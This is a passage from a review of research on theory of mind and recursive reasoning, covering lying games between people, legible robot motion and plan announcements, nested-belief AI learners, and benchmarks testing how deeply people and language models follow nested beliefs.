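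Signallers' choices clustered at the announced number and at two and four above it. Receivers' choices clustered at one, three and five above it, and in both roles the clusters became smaller as the distance increased. Top and colleagues conclude that people usually use no more than second-order theory of mind. But the distance may overstate how deeply some players were reasoning. After several lies, both players may assume that the signaller will play two above the signal, and start reasoning from there.

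A suspicious receiver also makes things harder for an honest signaller. If she always responds to 7 by playing 10, he cannot help her by keeping his word. He has to announce 7 and play 9, or announce 5 and play 7. Until he has been honest often enough for her to trust him, a false signal may be the only way to help her score, which is a reason to establish trust early. Top and colleagues cite Brok's *The Influence of Lying in a Negotiation Setting* (2023) for the finding that mutual honesty is the best policy in negotiation games such as Colored Trails.

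### Lying to someone who may not believe it

A liar often has to decide how large a lie to tell. *Designing and detecting lies by reasoning about other agents* (Oey, Schachner and Vul, 2022) describes a game in which a sender draws ten marbles from a box and reports how many are red. In one version, she earns a point for each red marble she reports and the receiver earns a point for each blue one. The receiver knows the proportion of red marbles in the box but cannot see the draw. He can accept the report or call it a lie. If he catches a lie, he gains 5 points and she loses 5. If he accuses her falsely, he loses 5 points and she still earns her points for the report.

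The researchers told participants to win by as many points as possible. Suppose a sender draws four red marbles. If the receiver believes her, she finishes four points ahead by saying seven and ten ahead by saying ten. If he challenges her, she finishes ten behind in either case. If he challenged all reports equally often, she would therefore have no reason to choose a smaller lie. But if he would challenge a report of seven 10 per cent of the time and a report of ten 60 per cent of the time, she would finish 2.6 points ahead on average by saying seven and 2 points behind by saying ten. So she needs to predict how his suspicion will change with what she says.

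The model describes the two decisions as follows, where *k* is the true number of red marbles and *r* the number reported:

- Value to the sender of reporting *r* ∝ Σ U(*r*, response, *k*) × P(response | *r*), summed over the receiver's possible responses.
- Value to the receiver of challenging *r* ∝ Σ U(challenge, *r*, *k*) × P(*r* | *k*) × P(*k*), summed over the possible true numbers.

U is the benefit to the player making the decision. P(response | *r*) is the sender's prediction about the receiver, and P(*r* | *k*) is the receiver's prediction about the sender. P(*k*) depends on the box. If 80 per cent of the marbles are red, about 30 per cent of draws contain exactly eight red marbles. If 20 per cent are red, this happens about once in 13,600 draws, so a receiver should be much more suspicious of a report of eight.

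In reference games, repeating the recursion leads to a stable result because the speaker and listener want the same thing. When their interests conflict, the recursion can cycle without settling, since each player may keep changing strategy to exploit the other. Oey and colleagues avoid this by assuming, as the cognitive hierarchy model does, that opponents reason to a mixture of depths.

In a test of the model, 212 students each played 100 rounds against a computer they believed was a person. Students lied more often when the truth was worse for them. For senders who earned points for red marbles, each additional red marble in the draw lowered the odds of lying by about 24 per cent. Students also adjusted the size of their lies, and their suspicion as receivers, to the proportion of red marbles in the box. This counts against the view that people just exaggerate the truth a little because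 they dislike lying, since the size of their lies would then not depend on that proportion.

A liar could still judge plausibility by asking what she herself would believe. In a second experiment, senders knew that the receiver had false beliefs about the box, and they tailored their lies to those beliefs. *Lies are crafted to the audience* describes a similar test, a game in which speakers and their audience have different beliefs. Such tests give better evidence that liars think about other minds. A sender needs only first-order theory of mind to predict what a receiver will find plausible, but she needs second-order theory of mind to predict what he will conclude about her motives. The experiments support the general model but do not establish how many steps of reasoning people take, because researchers usually choose the average depth in such models to match people's behaviour.

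Liars also consider what their listeners want to hear. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues found that people's lies fit a model in which liars expect wishful thinking from their listeners.

The rules of the marble game protect honest senders, who lose nothing when they are falsely accused. In other settings, suspicion can hurt innocent people. In *Leave a trace*, participants played suspects who might have stolen a snack, or detectives who tried to infer what had happened from the traces left behind. Suspects changed their behaviour to mislead the detectives, and detectives were less certain when they thought a suspect might be deceptive. An innocent person therefore gains less from leaving an innocent-looking trail, since a thief could leave one too. She may need evidence that a thief would find hard to fake.

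### Returns beyond second order

In *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013) simulated four competitive games. First- and second-order agents clearly outperformed less capable opponents, but third-order reasoning added comparatively little. In their paper on the Mod game, de Weerd and colleagues report that they found no advantage for fourth-order reasoning in such competitive settings. The table compares these results with the two negotiation studies.

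| Order added | Four competitive games | Alternating offers | Rival offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Clear advantage | Prevents breakdown, but a zero-order partner gains more | Advantage of 2 to 22 points over zero order against a zero-order rival |
| Second | Clear advantage | Large advantage over a first-order partner | Further gain, mainly if the rival uses theory of mind |
| Third | Small advantage | Not tested | Further gain for the reasoner but not the responder |
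| Fourth | No advantage | Not tested | No significant gain |

Each extra order of theory of mind adds less partly because, as in the Tacit Communication Game, it helps only against someone who reasons almost as deeply. The benefit of third-order reasoning therefore depends on the number of second-order opponents. De Weerd and colleagues describe simulations by Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau in which less successful agents gradually died out. Only agents of the highest order survived in a competitive game of hide-and-seek, while the population in a cooperative game settled at two thirds second-order and one third first-order agents.

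De Weerd and colleagues suggest that competition rewards deeper reasoning because competitors try to be unpredictable, which makes it harder to learn from their past behaviour. Partners who want to cooperate make themselves easier to predict, so simple learning works better.

Most people seem to stop at first or second order in strategic games. Top and colleagues cite *Estimating the Use of Higher-Order Theory of Mind Using Computational Agents* (Verbrugge, de Weerd and Diepgrond, 2018) as part of the evidence for this. Some students apparently reached fourth order in the Mod game, but they were helped by knowing their opponent's order, so they only had to reason one step further. People usually have to work out how deeply an opponent is thinking while they play.

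## Robots and AI learners that model what a person thinks of them

A robot's designer can decide in advance what the robot will represent about the people around it. Several research groups have chosen second-order theory of mind, because a robot that is meant to be easy to understand has to estimate what people think it is doing.

### Movements that reveal a goal

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguished two properties that roboticists had tended to treat as one. A predictable movement is the one an observer would expect if she already knew the robot's goal. A legible movement lets her infer the goal quickly and confidently when she doesn't know it. Suppose a robot arm is reaching for the right-hand of two bottles standing close together. A straight reach is predictable, but for most of the way the arm could be heading for either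 bottle. A reach that first swings out to the right is less predictable but more legible, like the clearer routes people took when showing a goal on a grid.

In the version by Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, the observer's inference amounts to

P(goal | movement so far) ∝ exp(−extra cost) × P(goal)

The extra cost is how much the movement so far has added to the lowest-cost trip from the start to that goal. If the arm reaches straight for the right-hand bottle, it adds nothing to the cost of reaching that bottle and 0.5 to the cost of reaching the other, so an observer who began undecided gives the right-hand bottle a probability of 0.62. If the arm swings out, adding 1 to the first cost and 3 to the second, the probability rises to 0.88. The robot adjusts its path to make this probability as high as possible throughout the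 movement, with more weight on the early part. The calculation produced exaggerated movements, a standard technique in animation, although nobody had programmed the robot to exaggerate.

Dragan and Srinivasa tested such movements with 432 people. Some of them watched a dot, a two-armed robot or a person reach for one of two objects, and stopped the video when they knew which object it was. On a score that rewarded fast, correct answers, where answering at random would have earned 2.5, legible movements averaged 6.75 and predictable ones 5.73. The difference was reliable but small, and explained about 2 per cent of the variation in scores.

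*Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) applies the idea to a robot arm that a person helps to steer. The robot infers what the person wants to reach and moves in a way that shows her which goal it has inferred. Users put in 27 per cent less effort, apparently because they could stop steering once they saw that the robot had the right goal, but the task took 12 per cent longer. Strictly speaking, this adds a layer of recursion, since the user learns what the robot has inferred about her goal.

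### Plans when the robot and the observer see different things

According to *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026), methods for legible motion differ in what the robot is trying to communicate, how the observer makes inferences, what information the observer has, and how the methods balance legibility against efficiency. The observer's information matters especially when the robot knows things about its surroundings that the observer doesn't.

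In *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, Michele Persiani and Thomas Hellström address this for robots that plan a sequence of separate actions. They use existing planning software that reads PDDL, a standard language for describing a task's starting state, goal and available actions. Their method has four steps:

1. The planner produces many different plans that reach the goal, up to 200 in their tests.
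2. A program translates the plans and the possible goals into the task as the observer understands it.
3. For each plan, the program estimates what the observer would believe about the goal after each action.
4. It picks the plan with the best average legibility, after subtracting a penalty for length.

In the third step, the program finds the cost of two plans for each possible goal, the lowest-cost plan overall and the lowest-cost plan that includes the actions seen so far. It divides the first cost by the second to get a ratio, R. The probability of the actions given that goal is proportional to exp(R/τ), where a smaller τ makes the observer favor goals with a higher R more strongly. Suppose the actions so far belong to the lowest-cost plan for goal A, so R is 1. For goal B, the lowest-cost plan has eight actions, or twelve if it must include those seen so far, so R is 0.67. With τ = 0.2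 and equal priors, the observer gives A a probability of 0.84.

Persiani and Hellström illustrate the second step with a scout robot searching for people in a building full of toxic gas. A commander outside follows its position on a map. The robot's sensors detect obstacles that her map doesn't show, and she thinks the robot could be heading for any room. The program therefore calculates legibility on the commander's map and path cost on the robot's own. The chosen route has a high path cost because it crosses some obstacles, but it stays as far as possible from the other rooms. A detour around the obstacles would be sensible, but the commander can't see them on her map and could think the robot was heading for another room.

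The researchers tested the method on nine standard planning domains. The table compares the chosen plans with the cheapest ones, averaged over all domains.

| Penalty for length | Legibility relative to cheapest plan | Length relative to cheapest plan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.54 | 2.09 |
| 0.01 | 1.16 | 1.36 |
| 0.1 | 1.01 | 1.00 |

The results behind these averages varied widely by domain. With no penalty and an observer who saw everything, plans in a logistics domain became about three times as legible and three times as long. In an intruder-detection domain, the method made no difference. In a block-stacking domain, plans grew to six times the minimum length because the robot could repeat actions to make its goal clearer.

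When simulated observers missed some of the actions, the results changed in ways that were hard to predict. With 80 per cent of the actions missed, the gain in legibility nearly disappeared in the logistics domain, while there was a small gain in the intruder domain. All these figures measure legibility by the program's own model of the observer. Persiani and Hellström leave tests with people to future work.

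A robot may also make more mistakes when it tries to be legible. *The Mirror Agent Model* (Persiani and Hellström, 2026) describes a simulated agent that learned to walk through tunnels on cells of one colour while avoiding obstacles. When the researchers rewarded it for making its colour preference clear, it kept away from other colours. At the strongest setting, its legibility rose by 70 per cent, but its chance of getting through a tunnel without hitting anything fell from 99 to 87 per cent.

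### Choosing what to announce

A robot that can talk doesn't have to rely on movement, but it still has to decide what to say first. Persiani and Hellström (2025), in *Informative Communication of Robot Plans*, measure how much a statement would tell the listener:

information gain = log P(statement | robot's plan) − log (average P(statement | plan))

The average covers all the plans the listener thinks the robot might have. Suppose she considers four plans equally likely. If all four include going to the warehouse doors, and the robot would be equally likely to mention it under each, she learns nothing from the announcement. If the robot announces an action that belongs to only one of the plans, she can identify the plan and gains two bits of information.

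Ten people took part in a test of this method. In each of twelve scenarios, they imagined meeting a robot in a warehouse corridor and asking for its plan. The robot was going to collect two objects and leave by one of three doors. It announced its actions one at a time, and after each one participants chose among three possible goals or said they didn't know.

In one ten-step plan, the informative order began with the two objects the robot would pick up and the door it would leave by. The usual order, from first action to last, began with "I will navigate to the central corridor." With the informative order, participants identified the goal 85 per cent of the time after hearing a fifth of the plan, or about two actions. To do as well, they needed about half the plan when the robot started from the last action and nearly all of it when it started from the first. Both differences were statistically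 significant (p = 0.04 and 0.0014).

The goal consisted of the objects and the door, so the informative order came close to announcing the goal itself, which a robot could do without calculating anything. All participants also began with the same information, so the study did not show whether a robot benefits from tailoring its announcements to what a particular person knows.

### States that contain other minds

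A robot can use an I-POMDP, an extension of the ordinary POMDP, to track what a particular person thinks. A POMDP specifies the possible states of the world, the actions, how actions change the state, what the agent may observe, how likely each observation is, and the rewards.

In a standard example, a player faces two doors, one hiding a prize and the other a tiger. She gains 10 points if she opens the prize door and loses 100 if she opens the tiger's. She can also listen for a growl, which loses her 1 point and indicates the tiger's door correctly 85 per cent of the time. If she has one move left, opening a door is better than listening only when she is more than 90 per cent sure where the tiger is. One growl makes her 85 per cent sure, and a second from the same side makes her 97 per cent sure.

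Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi add a second player. Whenever either player opens a door, the tiger's location becomes random again, so earlier growls no longer help locate it. Each player also hears creaks that suggest whether the other has opened a door. The other player opens a door when he feels sure enough of the tiger's location, so the first player can better predict when this will happen by keeping track of what the other has probably heard. An ordinary POMDP predicts this less well because it treats the other player as noise, like doors that sometimes open by themselves.

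The I-POMDP replaces each state with an interactive state, which combines a physical state with a model of the other agent. That model can include what the other agent believes, prefers and can observe. A level-2 agent has beliefs about the other agent's level-1 model, which contains a level-0 model of the first agent.

After each move, the agent gives more weight to models of the other agent whose predicted actions fit what it observed. It also updates the beliefs within each model to reflect what the other agent would have observed. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi assume that agents can neither see nor directly alter one another's models, so an agent that wants to correct another's belief must do something the other can observe.

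### A learner that tracks its teacher's beliefs

In *What Do You Think I Think?*, Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026) use a level-2 I-POMDP for an AI learner. A person teaches it a rule for sorting cards into two bins. The cards vary in colour, fill, number and shape, with three values of each. Each rule uses one of these features and assigns one value to each bin, while cards with the third value can go in either. For example, red cards might go in bin 1, blue cards in bin 2 and green cards in either. The teacher places a card, the learner makes a statement about the rule, and they repeat this until the teacher thinks the learner knows the rule. If she ends the session too early, it resumes.

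There are 24 possible rules. Suppose the learner just eliminates the rules that each placement contradicts. A red card in bin 1 leaves 16. Two more red cards in bin 1 leave four, if all three cards differ in fill, number and shape. Placing a green card in each bin then leaves only the right rule. But a teacher who sorts only red and blue cards can never narrow the rules to one, because she cannot rule out that red belongs in bin 1 and green in bin 2, or that green belongs in bin 1 and blue in bin 2.

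People are likely to make this mistake because of the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging how probable something is by how closely it resembles what they have in mind. Red and blue cards resemble the rule, so a teacher may overestimate how much they reveal and neglect the cards that would exclude other rules. Because of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for what fits one's expectations, she may also overlook doubts about shape in the learner's replies, since she expects statements about red and blue.

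The learner considers several models of the teacher, some with these biases and some without. In a biased model, the similarity between the card and the rule affects how strongly the teacher thinks the card supports the rule, and a parameter sets the size of this effect. After each placement, the learner shifts probability towards the models that predicted it. If the teacher keeps sorting red and blue cards when other cards would be more informative, the biased models become more probable.

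By default, the learner makes one confidence statement about something it would be useful to resolve, such as "I'm unsure if the Class is Color." The statement begins with "I know", "I think" or "I'm unsure if", depending on how certain the learner is. The learner adds an understanding statement when the teacher seems to overestimate or underestimate what it knows. It might then say "It seems like you want me to know the Class is Shape" and warn that the class could still be fill.

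The learner decides when to say this by multiplying three numbers: its own belief in a feature, the belief that the teacher seems to attribute to it, and the gap between the two. It speaks when the result exceeds a threshold that the researchers set by trial. Suppose the learner gives "the class is shape" a probability of 0.6, while the teacher seems to think it gives 0.95. If the learner is sure of its model of the teacher, the result is 0.6 × 0.95 × 0.35, or about 0.20. If its own belief were 0.9, the result would be about 0.04.

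This requires second-order theory of mind because the gap depends on what the learner thinks the teacher thinks it believes. The researchers did not test a first-order learner because it would behave like a zero-order one. A zero-order learner has beliefs about the rule, and a first-order learner adds beliefs about what the teacher thinks the rule is, but these are the same because the teacher knows the rule. The argument covers only beliefs about the rule. A learner could also notice that a teacher tends to repeat similar cards and ask for different ones without representing what she thinks it knows, but the study did not include such a learner.

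### What happened when people taught it

The researchers recruited 35 people and analysed data from 30, after excluding three who misunderstood the task and two whose sessions had a software fault. Each person taught three learners in varying order:

- The second-order learner worked as described above.
- The timed zero-order learner gave two confidence statements whenever the second-order model would have added an understanding statement.
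- The random zero-order learner gave two confidence statements at random times.

The main measure was the information gain of each card the teacher placed, as a proportion of the gain from the best available card. After feedback with a single statement, this proportion differed significantly between the three learners (F(2,58) = 7.163, p < 0.002). Teachers chose more informative cards with the second-order and timed learners than with the random one. Since single statements were always confidence statements, Callaghan and colleagues attribute the difference to timing. After feedback with two statements, the proportion was higher with the second-order learner than with either of the others (F(2,58) = 7.888, p < 0.0009), which suggests that the content of the understanding statements also helped.

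The second comparison is more convincing. The second-order model needs several cards to detect a bias, so it mostly gives two statements later in a session, when few informative cards remain. The random learner can give two statements from the start. When comparing cards placed after two statements, the researchers corrected for this by leaving out the random learner's earliest data. They describe no correction for single statements, where the same imbalance could favour the other two learners.

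| Other measures | Result for the second-order learner |
|---|---|
| Attempts to end the session | Slightly fewer than with the timed learner, but not significantly (p < 0.065) |
| Cards placed before ending successfully | Fewer than with the timed learner (p < 0.044), but no significant difference across all three (p < 0.082) |
| Cards placed after the learner knew the rule | No significant difference |
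| Time spent choosing cards | No significant difference |
| Length of session | No significant difference |
| Usefulness of feedback | Rated 3.62, compared with 3.14 for each of the others (significant) |
| Relevance of feedback | No significant difference |
| Teachers' confidence (four ratings) | No significant difference |
| Pleasantness and ease of teaching | No significant difference |

Better cards therefore saved participants little measurable effort. Callaghan and colleagues suggest the task was too simple, since many participants found a good strategy whichever learner they had. Many also wrote that the learners were equally easy to teach or impossible to tell apart. The researchers conclude that people taught the second-order learner better without necessarily noticing.

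### The cost of nested beliefs

The computation grows quickly as levels are added. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi show that if an agent considers at most M models at each level, solving an I-POMDP of level *l* takes about as much work as solving M to the power *l* ordinary POMDPs. With ten models per level, that is about 100 POMDPs at level 2 and 1,000 at level 3. Solving even one POMDP for a fixed number of moves is PSPACE-hard, so no known method stays fast as problems grow, and no algorithm can solve every case when the number of moves is unlimited.

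Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014), in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, reduce the computation needed to track another agent's beliefs by sampling those beliefs at each level and updating only the samples. The agent still has to search through an enormous number of possible plans.

Planning around another agent can require a large search even in a tiny world. *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues, 2025) simulates two agents that have to swap corners on a grid of nine squares. When neither models the other, both head for the centre and get stuck. An agent that predicts its partner's route goes around. Each agent has nine options per step, including staying still, so together they have 81 combinations of moves per step and more than half a million over the three steps they plan ahead. Pitliya and colleagues keep the search manageable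 by ignoring unlikely moves and observations.

Callaghan and colleagues' learner updates its nested beliefs but does not search for a plan. It chooses each statement by the rules described above, so it cannot choose one for the effect it might have several cards later. Updating beliefs is also easier with 24 rules and two biases than it would be in a kitchen or a factory, and the researchers acknowledge that they would have to reduce the computation required to use the method on more complex tasks.

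### When the robot's model of the person is wrong

The formula for legible motion assumes that observers only compare the possible goals with one another. If a movement adds 50 to the trip to one bottle and 53 to the trip to the other, the formula gives the first bottle a probability of 0.95, although the arm has gone far out of its way. Dragan and Srinivasa prove that a robot following the formula can exaggerate without limit.

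The researchers capped the cost of the movement at different levels and showed the results to 297 people. Legibility improved until the cap reached 40 and then levelled off. They had expected it to fall, so they showed another 90 people only the first half of some movements. With a cap of 320, people were less confident about the goal than with a cap of 40, and more inclined to think that the robot was going for neither object. A robot can avoid this by limiting how far it departs from what people expect, but the right limit may vary with the person and the situation.

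A robot also needs an accurate model of what people expect. Viewers of the two-armed robot did not find the movement meant to be predictable any more predictable than the legible one. When the researchers asked five more people how they thought this robot would reach for the object, each gave a different answer. One person expected it to push against the other object for support, while another thought its hand was so big that it would have to avoid that object.

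Sometimes the robot lacks information that the observer has. Fukuchi, Osawa and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Inference of Self-intention Attributed by Observer*, built an agent that estimates whether someone watching thinks it is looking for apples or pears. Its estimates correlated with people's judgments at 0.90 when it went straight to its target, but at only 0.46 when it first approached the wrong fruit. In another case, when the agent left the observer's view, it estimated that the observer would consider both fruits equally likely. But three participants favoured pears because they knew there were two of each fruit and could see an apple in the middle of the field, so the fruit out of view was more likely to be a pear. The agent had never seen that apple, so it could not have predicted this.

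A robot can look for such mistakes in how people behave around it. In *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction* (Brooks and Szafir, 2019), participants moved a character past a simulated robot that stood still, moved at random, headed for a fixed place or chased them. They knew which kind they faced. From their movements alone, a program identified what they believed about the robot 45 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance. Most of its errors were between the two robots that were safe to pass closely or between the two that were not. Knowing what people thought of the robot did not clearly help the program infer where they were going.

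The card-sorting learner also uses the teacher's behaviour to choose among models of her, but only among those its designers provided. If none fits, it still favours the one that predicts her actions best. Milli and Dragan found a similar danger in robots that wrongly assume someone is teaching. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi point out that adding more nested levels cannot remove the problem, since an agent with a fixed number of levels may always meet one that reasons more deeply.

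Unlike a robot that communicates only by moving, Callaghan and colleagues' learner can say what it thinks its teacher wants it to know, so a human teacher would know what to correct. In a simulation with an unbiased teacher, it said that she seemed to want it to know that squiggles went in bin 1, though her rule put diamonds there.

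## Nested-belief questions: how deep people and language models can go

The most direct way to find out how many layers of belief someone can follow is to tell them a story and ask about those layers. The nesting depth of a question is the number of mental states it names, so "Where does Ana think Ben thinks the bananas are?" has a nesting depth of two. Answering it requires second-order theory of mind, unless an easier method gives the same answer.

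### From children to adults

In 1985, Josef Perner and Heinz Wimmer tested second-order beliefs in children aged five to ten. Such a test works only if children who reason less deeply give a different answer. Suppose Ana and Ben leave bananas in a bowl. When Ben goes out, Ana moves them to a cupboard without noticing that he is watching through the window. Ana thinks Ben thinks the bananas are in the bowl, but a child who reports what Ben really thinks will say the cupboard.

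In *How Well Do People Perform on Novel Logic Puzzles*, Minculescu, Top and colleagues cite evidence that children start to answer second-order belief questions correctly between the ages of six and nine. Five-year-olds who fail usually give the first-order answer, so they already consider beliefs, but one layer too few. In one study, most eight- to ten-year-olds who understood a second-order belief in a story could not yet apply second-order reasoning in a strategic game.

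Adults seemed far better at this. Several groups, including Cathleen O'Grady and colleagues (2015), reported that most adults could follow four or five levels of nested belief, and a sizeable minority six to eight. Other researchers used this apparent ability to explain conversation, religion and fiction. It would be an exception, because people rarely go beyond one or two levels when they play strategic games or nest clauses.

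Wilson, Hruby and colleagues (2023), in *Is Recursive "Mindreading" Really an Exception to Limitations on Recursive Thinking?*, doubted it. They point out how fast the possibilities multiply. With A people and L things that each might believe, the number of possible chains of R beliefs is

A × L × ((A − 1) × L)^(R − 1)

When two people play hide-and-seek with two hiding places, there are 4 possibilities at level one and 64 at level five. With three people and two possible beliefs, there are 393,216 at level nine, yet some participants in the earlier studies answered level-nine questions correctly.

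Participants who answered correctly may not have followed the whole chain. One statement from those studies begins "Frank realised that Betty wanted Brian to think that Frank believed" and continues for five more layers. Participants had to say whether it was true or false, and it was false. Wilson and colleagues shortened it in every possible way by dropping layers from the beginning or the end, and 14 of the 16 shorter versions were also false, so a reader who gave up halfway would usually have answered correctly. The same problem affected more than half the questions in two of the main studies, including O'Grady's.

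Wilson and colleagues blocked this shortcut by writing stories in which most shortened chains lead to a wrong answer. In one, Peter leaves a drawing in a box in the garden. His sister Mary hides it behind a bush while their parents and Gran watch, then the wind blows it under the car without Mary seeing. After Mum goes indoors, Dad tells Mary to take it to the kitchen, but Gran suggests the study instead. Mary and Peter end up leaving it on a shelf in the living room, and Peter later moves it to his bedroom and tells Mum. Participants had to say where Peter thinks Mary thinks Mum thinks Dad thinks Gran thinks the drawing is. The right answer is the box, because Peter doesn't know about the trick.

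| Chain the reader follows | Answer |
|---|---|
| Gran | Study |
| Dad, Gran | Kitchen |
| Mum, Dad, Gran | Under the car |
| Mary, Mum, Dad, Gran | Behind the bush |
| Peter, Mary, Mum, Dad, Gran (full chain) | In the box |
| Peter | Bedroom |
| Peter, Mary | Living room |

Participants could reread the story as often as they liked and chose from seven answers, so guessing would be right about 14 per cent of the time. They got 80 per cent of level-five questions right with two of the older stories and 17 per cent with the new ones. A four-dollar bonus made no difference.

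In another experiment, participants who saw only the new stories were right 15 per cent of the time. A separate group was right 45 per cent of the time after being offered ten pounds for a perfect score, encouraged to take their time and use pen and paper, and led up to the final question one level at a time. The experiment cannot show which of these helped. Even in this group, most people answered correctly only at levels one and two. Some still made mistakes at level two, which many five- and six-year-olds manage in simpler stories, so part of the difficulty comes from keeping track of five people and seven places.

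Minculescu and colleagues found a similar decline with a logic puzzle. Cheryl gives Albert and Bernard ten possible dates for her birthday: 17 and 18 May, 14 June, 16 and 18 July, 15, 16 and 17 August, and 14 and 15 September. She tells Albert only the month and Bernard only the day. Albert says he doesn't know the date, which rules out June, the only month with one date. Bernard says he didn't know before but now does. Ruling out June leaves only one possible date for the 14th and at least two for every other day, so the birthday is 14 September. The solver has to consider what Bernard learned about what Albert knew, which takes second-order reasoning.

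Forty-two students completed eight such puzzles. They solved 82.1 per cent at first order, 51.2 per cent at second, 34.5 per cent at third and 2.4 per cent at fourth, where guessing would have given 8.3 per cent. Average times rose from about 131 seconds at first order to 262 at fourth. The harder puzzles also take more steps of ordinary logic, as Minculescu and colleagues acknowledge, so the students may have run out of working memory for reasons unrelated to thinking about other minds.

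### Why conversation still feels easy

These results sharpen an objection to recursive accounts of communication. If Ben can understand Ana only by working out what she intends him to think about her intentions, understanding her should be hard work, and it isn't. Wilson and colleagues distinguish three replies:

- Some researchers deny that conversation needs recursive mindreading at all.
- Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson accept that it does, but argue that a specialised mental system handles it.
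- Others, including Thom Scott-Phillips, hold that people's general ability to reason about minds is good enough.

The belief in a strong general ability relied on older tests that no longer support it. The results do not count against a specialised system, because such a system might not be available for answering questions about stories. But in that case such tests cannot detect it, so its defenders need some other way to show that it exists.

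People may also manage with little recursion. A shortened chain often gives the right answer, and many social routines, such as thanking a bus driver, may not require any mindreading. People can also build on earlier results. In a version of the number-picking game where the target is two thirds of the average, a player would need twelve steps of reasoning to get below 1. Most people take about two steps the first time they play, but their choices drift towards zero over repeated rounds because they start each round from where the last one ended.

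The garden story also differs from conversation in that Peter and his family hold four conflicting views of where the drawing is, and this difference may matter more. When Ana exaggerates her reach and can see Ben watching, both of them know from that one event what she wants, that he knows it and that she knows he knows. They could add layers without having to remember anything new. Beliefs at different layers fail to match mainly when someone is concealing something, like the employee who smiles so that his boss will see through the smile, and those cases are hard to follow.

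### Four layers, one event

*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turns this difference into a measure. Its example is the question "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?", which has four layers of belief. If all four people watched together when someone last moved the cake, that one event settles every layer, and the answer is the cake's new location.

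The same question is harder if the four people leave one by one:

1. All four see the cake on the table.
2. Dan leaves, and the others see it go into the fridge.
3. Carol leaves, and Amy and Ben move it to the cupboard.
4. Ben leaves, and Amy hides it in the oven.

Amy thinks the cake is in the oven. She thinks that Ben thinks it is in the cupboard, and that Ben thinks Carol thinks it is in the fridge. The last belief in the full chain is that the cake is on the table.

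A nested-belief question contains a series of chains that start with the outermost person and add one name at a time (Amy, then Amy and Ben, and so on). Each chain has a latest event that settled the belief, and the question's effective order is the number of different events among these. It is one when everybody watched together and four when they left in turn. A question has full effective order when this number equals its nesting depth.

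A question with full effective order can still have shortcuts. Dan thinks the cake is on the table, so someone who ignores the other three people gets the right answer. If Dan had crept back unseen and looked in the oven, that shortcut would fail, and the question would be "shortcut-resistant" by the paper's definition, which compares the right answer with the object's real location, the innermost person's own belief, and every shorter chain that starts with the outermost person. But a reader who worked out only what Carol thinks Dan thinks would still get the right answer, the table. The garden story excludes such shortened chains, so the two tests block different shortcuts.

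You and colleagues then calculated the effective order of the most deeply nested questions in three existing tests for language models.

| Test | Nesting depth | Questions | Average effective order | Full effective order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 2 | 1,998 | 1.36 | 36.2% |
| ExploreToM | 2 | 3,298 | 1.07 | 6.6% |
| Hi-ToM | 4 | 120 | 2.07 | 2.5% |

Only three of Hi-ToM's 120 fourth-order questions needed four separate events. In just over half of the cases where a layer in Hi-ToM added nothing, the extra person had seen the same event as someone already in the chain. In another third, people had seen different things, but nothing had happened to the object in between. In the rest, a statement settled several layers at once. For 85 per cent of the fourth-order questions, the right answer matched the object's real location or the answer to a shorter chain.

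Hi-ToM's answer key is also inconsistent. Each question appears twice, with different instructions, and for 55 of the 120 fourth-order questions the two copies have different official answers. Fourth-order scores are therefore weak evidence for or against fourth-order reasoning.

### The HOPTOM test

For their new test, HOPTOM, You and colleagues decided who would see what before they wrote the stories. The test has 200 texts, half narratives and half dialogues, each with five questions of full effective order at nesting depths from one to five. In September 2026, the researchers put these questions to four language models, asking for direct answers with no list of options. They also tested 20 people on three of the stories. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

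| | First order | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0 | 62.0 | 58.5 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5 | 33.0 | 42.5 | 16.0 | 21.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5 | 34.5 | 41.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0 | 49.0 | 32.5 | 14.5 | 14.0 |
| Average of the models | 73.5 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 20.0 | 21.9 |
| People | 58.3 | 31.7 | 58.3 | 6.7 | 11.7 |

The small rise at fifth order for two of the models may be a side effect of the design. In these questions, as in the cake story, each added layer depends on an earlier event, so a model that names one of the first places in the story is more likely to be right on deeper questions.

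Participants could not look back at the story, while the models' input included the whole text, so the human scores do not show that people reason less well than the models. People got only 58.3 per cent right even at first order, which suggests that they had forgotten much of what happened. The fourth-order figure amounts to four correct answers out of 60.

The models' scores also depend heavily on how the researchers tested them. With extended thinking, which lets a model reason at length before it answers, the four-model average rose to 60.5 per cent at fourth order and 57.9 per cent at fifth. Offering seven possible answers raised Claude Opus 5.5's score from 34.0 to 92.4 per cent across all the narrative questions, but raised GPT-6 Sol's by only 2.9 points and lowered DeepSeek-V4-Pro's by 6.2. Options can help a model eliminate wrong answers, but a gain of 58 points is so large that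 the open questions probably underestimate what Claude Opus 5.5 can work out. The figure of 20 per cent is for quick, unaided answers and is not an upper limit on what these models can do.

Each text also has four control questions that name as many layers as the full-order questions but can be answered by a shortcut, either because layers share an event or because a simpler question has the same answer. These shortcuts can raise scores considerably. At fourth order, people got 41.7 per cent of the controls right, compared with 6.7 per cent of the full-order questions. At second order the figures were 76.7 and 31.7 per cent, but at third order the controls were no easier. GPT-6 Sol also did better on the fourth-order controls than on the full-order questions, by a smaller margin. The other three large models did badly on both, which suggests that they did not find the shortcuts.

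### Where the wrong answers come from

You and colleagues studied the errors of two smaller models whose internal workings they could inspect, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B. On fourth-order questions, 75 per cent of Gemma's wrong answers and 50 per cent of Qwen3's would have been right for a shorter chain of beliefs. In the cake story, such an error would be saying "the fridge", which is where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks the cake is. On shortcut-resistant questions of second order and above, both models scored about 10 per cent.

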